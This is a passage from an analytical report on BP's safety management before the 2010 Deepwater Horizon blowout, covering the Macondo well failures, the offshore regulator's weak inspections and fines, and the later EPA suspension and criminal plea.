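In BP's 2009 annual report, Hayward wrote that 47 of the 54 sites in exploration and production had moved to OMS, and that the rest of the company should follow by the end of 2010. BP also said it had rolled out OMS in the Gulf by December 2009. But an employee in the Gulf drilling unit told investigators the unit had "just started this year" with OMS, meaning 2010. The table uses information from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board to compare the rollout with the date of the blowout.

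| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2006 | BP announces OMS |
| 2007–2008 | Pilot projects, then a wider rollout |
| October 2008 | BP issues a new standard for drilling under OMS |
| December 2009 | BP's stated date for rollout in the Gulf |
| Early 2010 | Gulf drilling unit starts introducing OMS |
| 14–15 April 2010 | BP first trains its Gulf well site leaders in the 2008 drilling standard |
| **20 April 2010** | **Blowout** |
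| June 2010 | Planned date for bringing Gulf risk management into line with BP's group-wide practice |
| 18 September 2010 | Process safety conditions due to take effect in the Deepwater Horizon contract |

Well site leaders represent BP on a rig and supervise the work. If those on the Deepwater Horizon attended the training on the 2008 standard, they did so less than a week before the blowout.

The delay affected how BP judged the dangers of the Macondo well, which blew out. The well's planners used Beyond the Best, a process from 2001 that BP had designed to make drilling more efficient. Under this process, a risk was anything uncertain that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". The planners rated the impact of losing control of the well as medium because they were thinking of a damaged or abandoned hole, which they expected to cost $1 million to $3 million, and not of a blowout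 that could kill people.

Because the risk was rated medium, BP's rules required further precautions only "where cost beneficial", so the planners accepted the risk and proposed nothing more. OMS would have required them to assess the danger to people and the environment separately, and to reduce it as far as was reasonably practicable. Under that test, a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A draft internal plan had already warned that the Gulf unit's registers often left out major accidents, but BP did not revise the Macondo register.

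Gulf staff also missed a chance to learn from a warning in the well. On 8 March 2010 oil or gas entered it, which is known as a kick, and the crew took more than half an hour to respond. BP's drilling standard required staff to report the kick in the company's incident system, which should have led to an investigation of the causes, but BP neither filed the report nor investigated. One of its well site leaders later said that he had not known about the requirement and that deepwater staff did not normally report kicks in this way.

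OMS might not have prevented the blowout. Hayward also wrote in his letter that all of BP's refineries were using the system, yet that same year OSHA alleged 439 new willful violations at Texas City. A site could evidently adopt OMS without its equipment meeting the standards. Still, a proper study of blowout risk would at least have made BP ask which safeguards it was relying on and whether they worked.

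### The rigs BP hired

BP owned only one of the rigs it used in the Gulf, on its Thunder Horse platform. It hired the others from Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed most of its crew. BP decided how to drill the well, but Transocean's safety system governed daily work on the rig. OMS could therefore affect that work only if the two companies agreed on how to combine their systems.

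In May 2008, almost two years before the blowout, the leaders of BP's Gulf drilling unit were given a presentation on how to involve contractors in managing the risk of major accidents. Prompted partly by the Baker report, it proposed that BP and its contractors list the barriers that prevent a blowout and agree who was responsible for each. This is the clearest evidence that the lessons of Texas City reached the Gulf. But investigators found little sign that BP pursued the plan with contractors, and no record that BP or its drilling contractor assigned responsibility for the barriers at Macondo.

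BP then missed another opportunity in its contract with Transocean. Under its own rules, BP was supposed to try to add OMS requirements to existing contracts immediately or at renewal. When it amended the safety terms for the Deepwater Horizon on 28 September 2009, it instead inserted the program that OMS had replaced. It also included some process safety conditions but postponed them until the contract's renewal a year later.

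The companies did have a "bridging document", meant to close gaps between their two safety systems. It was five pages long, and its main table covered six subjects:

- fall protection
- personal protective equipment
- travel
- general safe work practices
- incident reporting
- diving

The document that joined the two systems did not mention process safety or cover well control, the most dangerous part of the job. In February 2010 a BP team reviewed such documents at its contractors' rigs and found that most were outdated or poorly understood.

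BP was meanwhile studying its worst risks through its Major Accident Risk process. In January 2010 it ranked blowouts among the two greatest risks in Gulf drilling and put the Deepwater Horizon in its high-risk category. BP's rules called for a study with the contractor's cooperation, but it did not carry one out on the Deepwater Horizon or any other hired rig. The resulting safety plans applied only to rigs BP owned, which left out most of its Gulf drilling.

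Such a study might have produced useful information. Transocean's 2009 review of its wells counted six cases in the previous year in which fluids surged up the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig. The review advised crews to treat every positive sign as a kick and close the well quickly.

Transocean had its own, stricter methods for assessing major hazards, but said it did not use them on the Deepwater Horizon because US regulations did not require them. ISHN's *CSB* reports that both companies' policies went beyond the regulations. BP did not follow many of its own rules, and an inspector who checked only for compliance with the law could therefore have found nothing wrong with that.

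### What managers were measured and paid on

The Baker panel had asked for two kinds of process safety indicators at the refineries. "Lagging" indicators count things that have already gone wrong, such as leaks. "Leading" indicators, such as overdue equipment tests, can warn of trouble beforehand. BP's Gulf business compiled its figures in an internal report called the Maroon Book, whose 2009 edition included the following:

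| Measure | Figure for 2009 |
|---|---|
| Worker deaths | 0 |
| Recordable injury frequency | 0.9 for BP, 0.54 for contractors |
| Incidents with high potential for harm | 11, of which 1 involved process safety |
| Leaks from equipment | 26 for BP, 2 for contractors |
| Overdue inspections and tests | No figure |
| Major Accident Risk studies completed | No figure |
| Actions from those studies completed | No figure |
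| Well kicks | Not included |

BP had started to measure process safety, since it counted leaks and fires as well as injuries. But leaks are a much better guide to the condition of a refinery or production platform than to the danger of drilling a new well. A drilling manager needs to know how often kicks occur and how quickly crews react. Several rigs that BP hired from Transocean had kicks, but the Maroon Book did not count them. The Orange Book, which covered BP's worldwide exploration and production business, used the same kinds of data and set no targets for improvement, so BP's directors had no better view of the problem.

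BP employees connected with the Macondo well had annual performance contracts with targets for injury rates, training and compliance with company policy. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that these contracts had no goals for improving process safety, and that safety counted for less than measures such as drilling speed.

BP's cost targets were much clearer. A former vice president for drilling testified to "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009, while BP significantly raised his production targets. He cut costs by hundreds of millions of dollars and increased production. The vice president in charge at the time of the blowout also had cost goals, partly because oil prices had fallen, but his contract had no matching goals for process safety. BP cut its 2009 drilling budget by about 10 percent.

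The former vice president also told investigators that he had tried to keep this pressure away from well site leaders. This is only his account, but it is a reason not to assume that a budget cut in Houston explains a particular decision on the rig. Safety+Health's *Poor risk assessment contributed to BP spill* reports that the offshore regulator found BP had made decisions to save time and money without regard to risk. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) is less harsh, describing saving rig time as normal in the industry but faulting BP for having no reliable way to check whether the savings increased the overall risk.

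Transocean's bonuses had similar weaknesses. In 2009, safety determined 20 percent of the total, financial results 70 percent and new rigs 10 percent. The safety portion depended on injury rates, the potential severity of incidents and dropped objects. Eleven people died on Transocean's rig in 2010, but the company still reported awarding bonuses for its best year ever in safety.

According to EHS Today's *Deepwater Horizon* (2011), a federal investigation concluded that BP, Transocean and the cement contractor Halliburton rewarded employees for finishing wells quickly but not for finishing them safely. This is slightly too strong for BP and Transocean, which also rewarded low injury rates. But a manager could meet those injury targets without doing anything to prevent a blowout.

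### Why the lesson did not carry over

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, wrote a book about each accident. *Failure to Learn*, his book on Texas City, concentrates on the company's structure. BP was decentralized, and its safety specialists had too little authority over site managers. Bonuses directed attention to costs and injury rates, and bad news did not reach senior management. BP therefore kept failing to apply the lessons of earlier accidents, including those at Grangemouth.

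In *Disastrous Decisions*, his book on the Gulf blowout, Hopkins argues that engineers concentrated on commercial risks, such as losing the well, and gave too little thought to a blowout. The well had several lines of defense, but people took less care with each one because they assumed the others would work. He also argues that a company needs different indicators for drilling than for refining.

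The two explanations are compatible. By 2010 many people at BP knew that process safety was different from personal safety, so the company had learned more than it had after Grangemouth. But it had learned this mostly from a refinery, and someone still had to work out what it meant for a drilling crew. The 2008 presentation was a serious attempt to do that. If BP had made one executive responsible for carrying out the plan, with a deadline and a bonus that depended on it, the lesson would have been more likely to reach the rig.

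Leveson, the Baker panel member, doubts that outsiders can force a company to make such changes. In *Will this be BP's last apology?* (Whitford and Elkind, 2012), she says that safety depends on top management's values, which threats and oversight cannot change. She may be right about values, but an outsider could easily have checked for many of BP's failures in the Gulf by asking for the risk study on the Deepwater Horizon, reading the five-page bridging document or looking up the training dates.

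BP's own account put less weight on its management. The company presented the Texas City explosion as the tragic mismanagement of a single facility. After the Gulf blowout, Hayward told Fortune, "This isn't BP. It's an industry accident." This second claim has some support. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Panel*, the National Commission also saw a system-wide problem, because Transocean and Halliburton had made serious mistakes and worked for oil companies all over the world. But the industry's faults do not explain why BP left its own new safety rules out of the rig's contract.

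After the blowout, BP's internal investigators recommended that the company require hazard reviews of the rigs it owned and those it hired (Insurance Journal, 2012). A BP spokesman said the company had developed more rigorous safety indicators since the accident.

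## The Macondo blowout and the offshore regulator's powers

BP had barely begun applying its new safety rules in the Gulf by April 2010, so a small team of BP engineers in Houston and two well site leaders on the rig decided the last steps at Macondo largely among themselves. BP's contractors, Transocean and Halliburton, also made serious mistakes. The offshore regulator, MMS, could have rejected BP's plans, fined the company or stopped the work, but it saw few of the most important decisions.

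### The cement

BP leased the site from MMS in March 2008 for just over $34 million. The fullest account of what went wrong there is *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling.

Oil and gas in deep rock are under high pressure. Drillers hold them back with mud, a heavy fluid that fills the well. Oil and gas flow in if the mud is too light, but mud that is too heavy cracks the rock and leaks away. On 9 April the mud at Macondo cracked the rock 18,193 feet below sea level. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP's engineers decided they could not safely drill to the planned 20,200 feet and stopped at 18,360.

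BP had found enough oil to justify producing it and planned to seal the well until a smaller, cheaper rig could take over. The crew lowered a steel pipe, the production casing, to the bottom. Halliburton then had to pump cement down the pipe and up around the outside, where it would harden and keep oil and gas out of the well.

BP's engineers worried most about cracking the rock again, and they made several choices that reduced the pressure on it but also made a good seal less likely. They circulated about 350 barrels of mud before cementing, though cleaning the well fully would have taken 2,760. They kept the pumping rate to 4 barrels a minute or less, though a faster flow clears mud better. They used only about 60 barrels of cement, enough to reach 500 feet above the highest oil and gas, which met MMS's rule but not BP's own guideline of 1,000 feet.

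BP also used only six centralizers, devices that hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. The original design called for at least 16, but the supplier had only six of the type BP preferred. When a Halliburton engineer's simulation showed that six were too few, BP flew 15 more to the rig. John Guide, who led BP's well team, objected that they were the wrong type, could come loose and would take ten hours to install, so the crew didn't use them. BP's investigators later said the team had been wrong about the type. The commission could not establish whether more centralizers would have prevented the blowout.

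Halliburton was responsible for the cement mix, which it lightened with nitrogen bubbles. If this foamed cement is unstable, the bubbles merge before it sets and leave it porous. Two Halliburton laboratory tests in February and one in mid-April indicated that the mix was unstable. Halliburton sent BP one of the February results without pointing out the problem, and the commission found no evidence that BP examined it. The laboratory then changed the test conditions and got an arguably acceptable result, but Halliburton may not have had that result when its crew finished pumping at 12:40 a.m. on 20 April.

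A team from Schlumberger, another oil services company, was waiting on the rig to test the cement with acoustic instruments. BP sent the team home because no fluid had leaked into the rock during the cementing. That was a good sign about the condition of the rock, but it was little evidence of where the cement had gone or whether it would hold.

### The negative-pressure test

The negative-pressure test was the only remaining check on the cement at the bottom of the well. In this test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well below that of the oil and gas outside, then watches for anything leaking in. If the well is sealed, no fluid flows out, and the pressure stays at zero after the crew closes the pipe.

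BP's plan put unusual stress on that cement. The crew would replace the mud in the riser and in the top 3,300 feet of the well below the seabed with seawater, which is about 40 percent lighter. This would lower the pressure at the bottom by about 2,350 pounds per square inch (psi), leaving the fluid in the well too light to hold back the oil and gas. BP also chose to empty the riser of mud before setting a second cement plug higher up. During that work, the bottom cement would be the only barrier unless the crew closed the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. BP changed the procedure several times in the last two weeks without a formal review of the risks.

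The crew began the test at 5 p.m. The first time they released the pressure in the drill pipe, they could not get it below 266 psi, and it jumped to 1,262 psi when they closed the pipe. They tightened a leaking seal and tried twice more. The pressure fell to zero both times, but then rose to at least 773 psi on the second attempt and 1,400 psi on the third.

According to BP employees who were there, Transocean's Jason Anderson attributed the readings to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser pressed on a rubber seal and raised the pressure below it. Anderson died that night, so he could not give his own account. BP's well site leader Don Vidrine asked for another test using the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. Nothing flowed from it for 30 minutes, but the pressure in the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi. Because the two pipes led to the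 same place, they should have shown the same pressure.

The commission concluded that only a leak into the well could explain the 1,400 psi. The kill line may have been clogged. To separate the mud from the seawater, BP had used thick fluids left over from plugging cracks, which nobody at BP or on the rig had used for this purpose before. Pumping them through the well first let BP legally dump them overboard instead of disposing of them onshore as hazardous waste.

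At 8 p.m. BP's well site leaders, in consultation with the Transocean crew, declared the test a success. Neither company had a written procedure for the test or had formally trained its staff to interpret the results, and MMS did not require it. An interim report by the National Academies, which advise the government on science and engineering, said that the decision to continue despite the test results precipitated the accident.

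### The missed signs and the blowout preventer

At 8:02 p.m. the crew began pumping seawater to push the mud out of the riser. Transocean's drillers and a technician from a Halliburton subsidiary were supposed to watch for oil or gas entering the well.

| Time | Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 9:01 p.m. | Drill-pipe pressure began rising, though the pumping rate was constant | Nobody appears to have noticed |
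| 9:08–9:14 | Pressure rose by about 250 psi with the pumps off | Crew restarted the pumps |
| About 9:30 | Drill pipe and kill line showed different pressures | Crew stopped the pumps but left the well open |
| 9:30–9:36 | Pressure rose by 550 psi | Crew released it, and it climbed again |
| 9:39 | Pressure began falling, probably as oil and gas pushed mud up the well | None known |
| 9:40–9:43 | Mud poured onto the rig floor | Crew tried to close the well |
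| 9:49 | First explosion | |

The crew lost two of the best ways to detect a leak because it was moving mud between tanks and, after 9:08, sending fluid overboard without passing it through a flow meter. Transocean had received a warning on 23 December 2009, when gas entered the riser of one of its North Sea rigs in similar circumstances, after the crew had declared a negative-pressure test successful. That crew closed the well in time. Transocean sent an advisory to some of its North Sea rigs on 14 April 2010, but the company said the advisory never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

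When mud reached the rig floor, the Transocean crew sent the flow into a device that separates small amounts of gas from mud. The flow overwhelmed the device. Sending the flow overboard instead would have lowered the risk of ignition and might have given the crew more time.

Transocean's blowout preventer was the last defense. The crew closed two sets of seals around the drill pipe, but gas was already above them and the flow may have been too strong for the seals. After the first explosion, a crew member pressed the emergency disconnect button. This should have closed the blind shear ram, a pair of blades that cut the pipe and seal the well, but the rig never disconnected. An automatic backup should then have closed the blades. Investigators found low batteries in one of its two control units and faulty valves in the other. A forensic examination for the government, finished after the commission's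 report, concluded that drill pipe trapped between the blocks that hold the blades had kept them from closing fully.

The National Commission listed nine decisions that increased the risk, each of which had a safer alternative. BP's onshore staff made six of them. According to the commission, Halliburton and perhaps BP decided not to wait for the cement tests, BP and perhaps Transocean decided not to investigate the pressure test further, and Transocean and perhaps BP decided to carry out distracting work during the final hours. Seven of the nine decisions saved time. The commission could not say whether anyone had knowingly taken a bigger risk to save money.

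### The deaths and the size of the spill

The explosions and fire killed 11 men and seriously injured 17. Oil flowed for 87 days. The government estimated the total at about 4.9 million barrels, but the federal court that heard the civil case found that 4 million had left the well. *A Canary in a Coal Mine* (André, 2020) reports the court's finding that 3.19 million of those barrels entered the Gulf. BP had captured the rest. André, a law professor, worked on the government's side of the case.

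At the Clean Water Act's maximum of $4,300 per barrel, the gap of about 900,000 barrels was worth almost $3.9 billion.

### What MMS approved

MMS had the clearest chance to intervene on 16 April, when BP asked to set its second cement plug 3,300 feet below the seabed. The rules normally allowed no more than 1,000 feet, and MMS could make an exception only if the alternative was at least as safe. An official approved the request in less than 90 minutes, after BP persuaded him that it needed the extra depth to install a device for locking down the casing. BP's specialist in these devices told the commission that he had recommended about 1,300 feet.

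BP then changed the procedure again, and the regulator later cited the company for using unapproved steps. MMS concentrated on a well's initial design and paid much less attention to changes made during drilling, as did BP in its own reviews.

The department's own review, *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (Lewis, Kendall and Suh, 2010), describes an overstretched agency. It found that requests to modify permits in the New Orleans district rose from 1,246 in 2005 to 2,136 in 2009. Some companies called one district office after another until an engineer said yes.

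MMS also had a financial interest in drilling. It collected about $12 billion a year in royalties, according to the House Oversight Committee (2012). Flournoy, Shapiro and colleagues argue in *The BP Catastrophe* that concern for this revenue could influence enforcement, and that friendships and shared careers had made MMS too close to the industry. They quote a district manager who told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Their paper comes from an advocacy group and had funding from a trial lawyers' association, but the department's review supports part of the criticism. Most of the inspectors interviewed for the review said companies often pressed them to report fewer violations.

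### The rig's inspection record

MMS aimed to inspect each drilling rig at least once a month. An MMS official explained in Fox News' *Federal inspections on oil rig not as claimed* that this was agency policy, not a regulation. None of the staff interviewed for the department's review could produce a written directive.

Inspectors missed at least 16 monthly visits to the Deepwater Horizon after January 2005, according to an Associated Press investigation in the Press Herald. The Los Angeles Times' *Oil rig missed inspections, records show* (2010) found that they missed nearly a third of the monthly visits in the 28 months before the blowout. Some gaps may have had innocent causes, since an Interior Department official told Strickler that bad weather or a move to another site could prevent a visit (*BP Rig Missed 16 Inspections Before Explosion*).

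The inspectors who visited found little wrong. They had issued five notices of violation since 2001, and MMS eventually dated the last one to August 2003. Their last three visits, in February, in March and on 1 April 2010, took two hours or less each. In their reports, they described the blowout preventer as working properly.

More visits of this kind probably would not have prevented the blowout, because BP and its contractors made nearly all the critical decisions after 1 April. An inspector would have needed to be on the rig during the negative-pressure test and know how to interpret the results. MMS had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf, gave them no formal certification, and did not require them to watch operations. Some inspectors relied on company employees to explain the equipment. Several said that operators stopped work in an area when inspectors arrived.

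### How MMS used its fines

Many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day to run a facility, far more than MMS's maximum fine of $35,000 a day per violation. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that this limit applied even if a one-day accident killed someone. Most violations led to no fine. In 2009, MMS issued 2,298 notices, referred 87 for possible penalties and collected $919,000. A case could take almost a year, or longer if the company appealed.

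MMS often charged far less than the maximum. Dominion Exploration & Production asked for permission to produce from a well with a pressure problem, and MMS refused. The company removed the plug and produced for 279 days anyway. BSEE, MMS's successor for safety enforcement, records a penalty of $697,500, or $2,500 a day. A higher legal limit would not have raised that fine unless MMS had also become willing to use its full powers.

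BP's fines were also small. In 2007 it paid $41,000 over a loss of well control, which covered 11 days of one violation and one day of another, or about $3,400 for each day. Workplace Fairness' *Exploding Rig's Operator Has History of Safety Violations* also lists fines of $80,000 for bypassing pressure safety devices on four wells and $70,000 for low pressure in a firefighting system. BP does not appear in BSEE's *2008 Civil Penalties*. In November 2010 BP paid $30,000 over a worker's fall a year earlier, on a job where Transocean was the contractor, according to BSEE's *2010 Civil Penalties*.

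MMS's more effective tool was the shut-in, an order to stop a piece of equipment or a whole facility until the operator fixed the problem. It took effect immediately, and a day's lost production at a large facility could cost as much as all the fines MMS collected in 2009. MMS shut down 121 facilities in the Gulf that year. But inspectors used shut-ins for hazards they could see, such as broken safety equipment, and at Macondo the danger was in a procedure that BP was still rewriting.

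### Why BP's onshore record counted for little offshore

When BP applied to change a well, an MMS engineer assessed the proposed work on that well, not how BP ran its refineries or pipelines.

MMS could act on a company's wider record through its power to disqualify an operator. The regulations required it to consider accidents, pollution, notices of violation, civil penalties and any other relevant factors. MMS could have treated a refinery explosion as a relevant factor, but it was not obliged to. BP's offshore record alone gave MMS little reason to use such a drastic power, partly because MMS had inspected lightly and fined little.

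After the blowout, Lewis and colleagues recommended that the regulator consider sanctions for repeat offenders, including companies whose individual violations were too minor for a fine. They also suggested that the financial guarantees required of operators depend partly on past safety performance. Both changes would have given more weight to a company's record, though the review did not specifically propose counting onshore violations. In 2011 the Center for Progressive Reform's *Too Big to Rein in, BP Continues Galloping Along, Unbridled and Unrepentant* complained that the Interior Department still would not bar BP from bidding on new Gulf leases.

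### The $45.7 million figure

In October 2011 the regulator issued 15 notices of violation over the blowout: seven to BP, four to Transocean and four to Halliburton. The department had never before issued such notices directly to contractors. The Center for Progressive Reform wrote that the regulator was asking the three companies to pay up to $45.7 million.

The regulator's announcement does not support that description. BSEE named no amount and said it would consider penalties only after a 60-day appeal period. Claims Journal (2011) also reported that the agency had not said how much the companies might owe. The figure matches the most that the law could allow if every violation lasted for all 87 days of the spill:

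15 violations × $35,000 per day × 87 days = $45,675,000

BP's share would be about $21.3 million, roughly the profit it made every eight hours in the second quarter of 2011. Even this is a generous estimate of what the regulator could charge, because an 87-day count makes sense for failing to prevent pollution, but a bad cement job or a faulty pressure test happens in a day or less. If the regulator had counted one day for each of the 15 violations, the total would have been $525,000.

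### The 2014 ruling on fault

On 4 September 2014, Judge Carl Barbier of the federal court in New Orleans ruled that BP had been grossly negligent and that Transocean and Halliburton had been negligent. He assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton.

The percentages divided responsibility for damages among the companies. The finding of gross negligence mattered more for the Clean Water Act penalty, because it allowed the higher rate per barrel. For the 3.19 million barrels that the court later found had entered the Gulf, the higher rate raised the maximum penalty from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion, more than 600 times the highest possible fine for BP's seven offshore safety violations. BP later settled for less than the maximum. The offshore regulator could not have used this penalty to discipline BP before the spill, because it applied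 only once oil had reached the water.

### The regulator since 2010

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup of MMS a month after the blowout and abolished the agency in June 2010. A temporary bureau took over its work. Salazar's plan gave royalty collection to a separate office, leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM), and safety enforcement to BSEE, which started work on 1 October 2011, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *BSEE issues 15 initial citations based on JIT's final report*.

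The new structure separated the people who enforced safety rules from those who sold leases. André describes how the government tightened drilling regulations after the spill but loosened them in 2019.

Fines for individual violations also remained small. A list from BSEE (2025) shows that Renaissance Offshore paid $26,323 in November 2023 for placing a diesel compressor, which could ignite gas, in a hazardous area. Arena Offshore paid $31,323 two months later for a pressure safety valve that was locked shut.

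On 3 April 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it would merge BOEM and BSEE into a new Marine Minerals Administration. The department said the merger would improve coordination and keep all existing safety rules. Jim Noe, an energy lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), attributed the merger to a long-standing wish for efficiency, not to pressure from oil companies. The environmental group NRDC objected that the government had separated the agencies to end dangerous conflicts of interest (*Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*).

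The merger reunites two of MMS's three main jobs, leasing and safety. The announcement does not mention moving royalty collection back, so the new agency should have a weaker financial conflict of interest than MMS did. Its workload may be a bigger problem. Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that the department plans to cut the agency's staff and funding while greatly expanding oil and gas leasing and starting the country's first offshore mining industry.

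## Sanctions used only after the blowout

Like the offshore regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could have acted on BP's wider record. It could exclude the whole BP group, including its Gulf drilling business, from new federal contracts and leases. EPA lawyers considered this for years before the blowout, but the agency did it only in November 2012, two weeks after BP agreed to plead guilty to manslaughter.

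### How exclusion from federal contracts works

A company convicted under the Clean Water Act automatically loses some federal business. The U.S. Code's *Federal procurement* bars agencies from buying goods or services from the company if it would do the work at the facility where the offense took place. The ban lasts until EPA certifies that the company has corrected the problem behind the conviction. The Clean Air Act has an almost identical rule, *42 USC 7606*.

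The company can still sell to the government from its other sites. EPA can prevent this in two ways, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Does this subpart apply to me?* (2013). It can extend a Clean Air Act exclusion to other facilities that the convicted company owns or operates, or it can suspend or debar the company itself. Suspension and debarment can also cover a parent company and its affiliates.

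EPA's suspension and debarment official decides whether to suspend or debar a company, usually on a recommendation from agency staff. The decision applies across the federal government, though the head of another agency can allow an exception for "compelling reasons". The aim is to protect the government from untrustworthy contractors, not to punish them, so the official has to judge whether the company can be trusted now. EPA said in May 2010 that it could consider how often a company's accidents happened, whether they formed a pattern, and the company's attitude before and after them, according to ProPublica's *EPA Officials Weighing Sanctions Against BP's US Operations* (2010).

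BP's convictions led to two automatic exclusions from federal contracts. EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) dates the one at Prudhoe Bay to 26 February 2008 and the one at the Texas City refinery to 20 March 2009. They had little effect on BP's government business. CNNMoney (2010) reported that in fiscal 2009 the Defense Logistics Agency, the Defense Department's purchasing arm, gave BP 26 contracts worth $2.2 billion, making it the military's largest fuel supplier that year.

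### EPA's talks with BP

Jeanne Pascal, an EPA lawyer in Seattle, handled BP's case from 1998 until she retired on 1 March 2010. The fullest account of her work is ProPublica's *Furious Growth and Cost Cuts Led To BP Accidents Past and Present* (2010), which relies heavily on her recollections but also on letters and emails from the time.

After the conviction over waste dumping at Endicott, BP's Alaska subsidiary avoided a wider exclusion by signing a five-year agreement with EPA. It required the subsidiary's head of health, safety and environment to report directly to its president. In 2003 BP asked to end the agreement early, but Pascal refused after workers complained to her. She said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Pascal Spills It on BP, Sporkin, and the Disaster in the Gulf* (2010) that about 35 workers contacted her while the agreement was in force. Some gave her documents about corroded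 pipelines, which she took to EPA's criminal investigators and the Justice Department. They told her they could not step in until there was an accident or evidence of a crime. The agreement expired in 2005, and the pipeline leaked in March 2006.

The 2007 conviction gave Pascal another chance to negotiate, because BP wanted EPA to lift the exclusion at Prudhoe Bay. By then BP had moved the Alaska safety chief several levels down the hierarchy. In October 2008, Pascal and a colleague demanded that BP reverse this change, but BP refused. BP Alaska told ProPublica that the reorganization was meant to clarify authority and strengthen safety.

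Pascal and BP also disagreed about the ombudsman, Stanley Sporkin. Pascal wanted his office to stay independent, while BP wanted to replace it with one of its own employees. She no longer trusted BP's progress reports on maintenance and asked for receipts showing what it had bought and whom it had paid. By 2009 she was also asking for extra oversight of BP's operations in the Gulf. No other sanction proposed before the blowout would have used the onshore convictions to put BP's Gulf business under new outside supervision.

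In January 2010 Pascal and her colleague wrote to BP that nothing had been done in two years. She was close to recommending that EPA exclude the whole company, but two days after the letter she fell at work and badly injured her shoulder. She retired with the case unresolved. EPA suspended the talks in May, after the blowout.

### Whether the military needed BP's fuel

Pascal often said she was cautious because the military depended on BP. She told Corporate Crime Reporter that a Defense Department fuel office had said BP supplied 80 percent of the fuel for US forces in Iraq. If EPA excluded the company, she expected the department to get an exception and keep buying from it, while EPA would have no right to audit BP. A negotiated agreement would at least have given EPA that right.

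But she also had evidence that the military could manage if she acted against BP. In the spring of 2009 she showed BP's general counsel an email from Normand Lussier, an official at the Defense Logistics Agency. Lussier had written, "You could do anything you wanted to BP and we could deal with it," and added that defense needs should not affect her decision.

The 80 percent figure comes from Pascal's memory of what officials told her, and it covers only Iraq. BP's share of all the agency's fuel purchases was nearly 12 percent in fiscal 2009 and, according to the Center for Public Integrity, 10.35 percent in fiscal 2011.

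EPA's eventual suspension of BP is a better test. The military kept its existing contracts and needed exceptions only for some new purchases. Nine days after the suspension, the Defense Logistics Agency's director allowed the agency to buy fuel without a contract at airports where BP was the only seller. In 2013 the agency's fuel office sought another exception for an airport in Romania that supported military flights. DLA Energy's *Compelling Reasons Determination Request* puts the cost of a three-year contract there at $17.4 million. Buying the same fuel without a contract would have added 25 cents per gallon, or about $1.2 million in total.

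The military did depend on BP in some places, but officials could deal with those cases individually. The suspension did not show that the military could replace BP immediately, but suspending BP in 2009 would not have required that either.

The more immediate reason EPA did not exclude the whole company seems to be that it kept negotiating without a deadline. Pascal still hoped for an agreement, so she did not send the papers for a final decision. She later said she would have excluded BP at once if she had concluded, while handling the case, that its culture was corrupt. Two senior EPA officials, speaking anonymously in Truthout's *BP Still Being Awarded Lucrative Government Contracts*, put more weight on the government's heavy reliance on BP and said various officials had raised national security. One of the two said the ultimate reason was a lack of interest in holding BP accountable.

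BP's size probably also helped it avoid exclusion. Government and private studies cited in the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Nuclear Option* found that agencies were much more likely to exclude small contractors than large ones. Pascal said BP executives seemed confident that the government would never dare to exclude the company.

### The November 2012 plea

On 15 November 2012 BP's Gulf drilling subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to 14 crimes and pay $4 billion. Prosecutors and BP defended the deal in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Memorandum in Support of Proposed Guilty Plea* (2013), and a judge in New Orleans accepted it on 29 January 2013. The table compares the agreed fines with the most a court could have imposed without the rule allowing a fine of twice the gain or loss.

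| Offense | Maximum without the rule | Agreed fine |
|---|---|---|
| Manslaughter (11 felony counts) | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Negligent discharge of oil (misdemeanor) | $2.175 million | $1.15 billion |
| Killing migratory birds (misdemeanor) | $15,000 | $100 million |
| Obstruction of Congress (felony) | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| **Total** | **$8.19 million** | **$1.256 billion** |

BP was fined $500,000 for each of the 11 deaths, the ordinary legal maximum. Together, these fines made up less than half a percent of the total. The fine for killing birds was 18 times as large as the fines for the deaths combined. The obstruction charge concerned BP's estimate to Congress during the spill that 5,000 barrels of oil were leaking a day. The civil court's later finding on the size of the spill implies an average of about 46,000 barrels a day.

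Besides the fine, the $4 billion consisted of $2.394 billion that BP had to pay to the National Fish and Wildlife Foundation to restore the Gulf coast, and $350 million to the National Academy of Sciences for work on preventing and responding to oil spills. Some accounts give a total of $4.5 billion because they include a separate $525 million settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

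As at Texas City, the size of the fine depended on BP's consent. Prosecutors were in an even weaker position this time. In 2012 the Supreme Court held in *Southern Union Co. v. United States* that a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any facts that raise the maximum criminal fine. Later that year a Texas judge refused to apply the gain-or-loss rule to the oil company CITGO, partly because doing so would have required something close to a second trial. If prosecutors had won every count against BP but lost the argument over the rule, the fine could have been 153 times smaller.

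BP probably agreed to pay the $4 billion criminal penalty because it also faced lawsuits worth billions of dollars and wanted to keep working with the government. The penalty was less than a tenth of BP's $42 billion estimate of the disaster's total cost, but more than three times the next-largest US criminal settlement, a $1.3 billion deal with the drug company Pfizer in 2009.

In the Texas City case, the court had treated BP Products as a first offender. After the blowout, prosecutors listed the earlier convictions in Alaska and Texas and told the judge that the penalty reflected the whole group's record. They did not say how much that record had added to the penalty, and BP pointed out in its part of the filing that the Gulf subsidiary itself had no criminal history.

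### How the probation terms compare with those of 2007

The new probation was longer than the two that BP accepted in 2007, and outsiders had more power to check its work.

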